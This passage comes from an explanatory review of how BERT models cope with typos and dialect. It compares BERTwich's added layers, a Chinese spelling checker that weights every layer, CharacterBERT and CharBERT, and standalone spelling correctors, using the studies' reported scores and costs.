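| Retrained, new top layer | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 56.7 | 73.0 |
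| Retrained, both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 59.7 | 73.8 |
| Retrained, two new top layers | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 58.2 | 73.9 |

Much of the damage in the first row occurs at the bottom of the network. After one layer, a mistyped word's vector has almost nothing in common with the vector of the correctly spelled word, and eleven more layers raise the similarity only to 0.24. Every word in the input has a typo, so the context that BERT would need for repair is damaged too. It might do better with a single error.

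Srivastava and Chiang take the other rows as a sign that the new layers learn to map the fragments of a misspelled word, such as "stud", "eb" and "t", onto the existing vector for "student". The results only partly support this. Adding a layer on top raised the similarity at layer 1, twelve layers below the new one, from 0.27 to 0.55, so the vectors improved in a layer other than the one added. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, and they did not report how similar the vectors of unrelated words became. Training only the new bottom layer, with the other twelve frozen, would be a better test of whether repair at the input is enough.

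The vectors also improved more than the scores did. Retraining and fine-tuning on text with errors raised the score from 51.5 to 73.8. The best arrangement of new layers added less than one point, well within the margin of error. Most of the retrained models did worse on clean reviews, scoring 88 to 89 compared with 91 for the original.

The extra layers helped more with dialect. The researchers fine-tuned a German BERT to recognise what a user wants and tested it on two unseen dialects. In South Tyrolean, "Wird es heute sonnig sein?" ("Will it be sunny today?") becomes "Wearts heint sunnig?" The original model scored 79.9 on this dialect, fine-tuning with errors raised that to 95.0, and adding a layer at each end raised it to 97.9. On Swiss German, fine-tuning with errors alone did best, at 90.1. The model with both new layers reached only 86.1, even though the similarity between its [CLS]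 vectors for Swiss German and standard German sentences had risen from 0.70 to 0.80.

### A spelling corrector that reads every layer

Most systems that use BERT take only the last layer's vectors. *Make BERT-based Chinese Spelling Check Model Enhanced by Layerwise Attention* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for correcting Chinese spelling that uses the vectors from every layer. A Chinese spelling error usually replaces one character with another valid one, so it is more like writing "form" for "from" than "natuee" for "nature".

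For each character i, the system asks which of its 13 vectors, from layer 0 to layer 12, are most useful. It joins the top-layer vectors of the character and its two neighbours into a query q_i and computes

s_i = softmax(q_i · K_i / √d), ĥ_i = Σ_ℓ s_i,ℓ h_i,ℓ

K_i holds one key for each layer, and d is the key's length. The weights s_i set how much each layer contributes to the final vector ĥ_i, from which the system predicts the correct character. Tenney and colleagues' probes also mixed the layers, but they used one set of weights per task, while this system computes new weights for every character.

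On a standard test from 2015, adding this layer attention to a BERT corrector raised its F1 score from 74.1 to 75.8. Also training the model to tag parts of speech raised the score to 77.6. The full system made 424 correct changes, compared with 418 for plain BERT, and reduced the number of wrong changes from 167 to 131. It mainly helped by leaving more correct text alone. In one example, plain BERT replaced a correct character in the word for "number" with a more predictable one. The full system put weight on layer 0, which still contains information about what the writer typed, and kept the character.

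Averaging all the layers gave an F1 score of 72.0, which was worse than plain BERT. The lower layers therefore help a corrector only if it can control when it uses them.

### Reading characters instead of fragments

Another remedy is to avoid splitting words into fragments. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) keeps BERT's 12 layers but replaces the table of token vectors at layer 0 with a small network that reads a word's characters. This network turns each character into 16 numbers, looks for patterns in stretches of one to seven characters, and computes a single vector of 768 numbers from the strongest match for each pattern. The misspelling "natuee" shares many patterns with "nature" and still takes up only one position in the sentence.

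The researchers trained CharacterBERT and an ordinary BERT under the same conditions and tested how well each could judge whether one sentence in a medical text follows from another. On clean text their scores differed by less than one point. When 40% of the test words were misspelled, both scored lower, but CharacterBERT was about five points ahead. Training on misspelled text helped both models, and CharacterBERT kept its lead. It took 55 hours to pretrain, compared with 26.5 for BERT.

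*CharBERT* (2020), which adds character information to BERT in a different way, reports a similar advantage. BERT's scores fell by more than 30% when almost every word of four or more letters had an error, and CharBERT's fell the least of the models compared.

Garí Soler and colleagues found that CharacterBERT's scores on word similarity varied much less across layers than BERT's, presumably because CharacterBERT reads each word's characters and has no fragments to join. It did about as well as BERT on nouns with a single meaning but generally worse on other words.

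### Where each remedy acts

The remedies act at different points between the input text and the model's output. The studies used different tests, so the table does not rank the remedies by effectiveness.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate spelling corrector | Before layer 0 | Its own mistakes reach BERT |
| CharacterBERT | Layer 0 | Twice the pretraining time |
| BERTwich | New layers below layer 1 and above layer 12, with retraining of the rest | About three days on one processor, and some accuracy on clean text |
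| Fine-tuning on text with errors | Potentially every layer | Needs errors like those in use |
| Chinese layer attention | After layer 12, using layers 0 to 12 | Small increase in training time |

A separate corrector is the easiest to add to an existing system, but BERT receives only the corrected text. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (2022) gives the example of a corrector that changes "aleph" to "alpha" in a mathematical text. It reports that such a corrector lowers BERT's score on film reviews by 0.5 to 2.0 points.

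Remedies at the input work best for non-words. They can do little about "hour" for "our", where the model needs the context that higher layers supply. Of these designs, the Chinese corrector comes closest to addressing that problem, but the researchers found that many of its remaining mistakes came from sentences with several wrong characters, especially consecutive ones. Speech recognition transcripts often have errors that close together.
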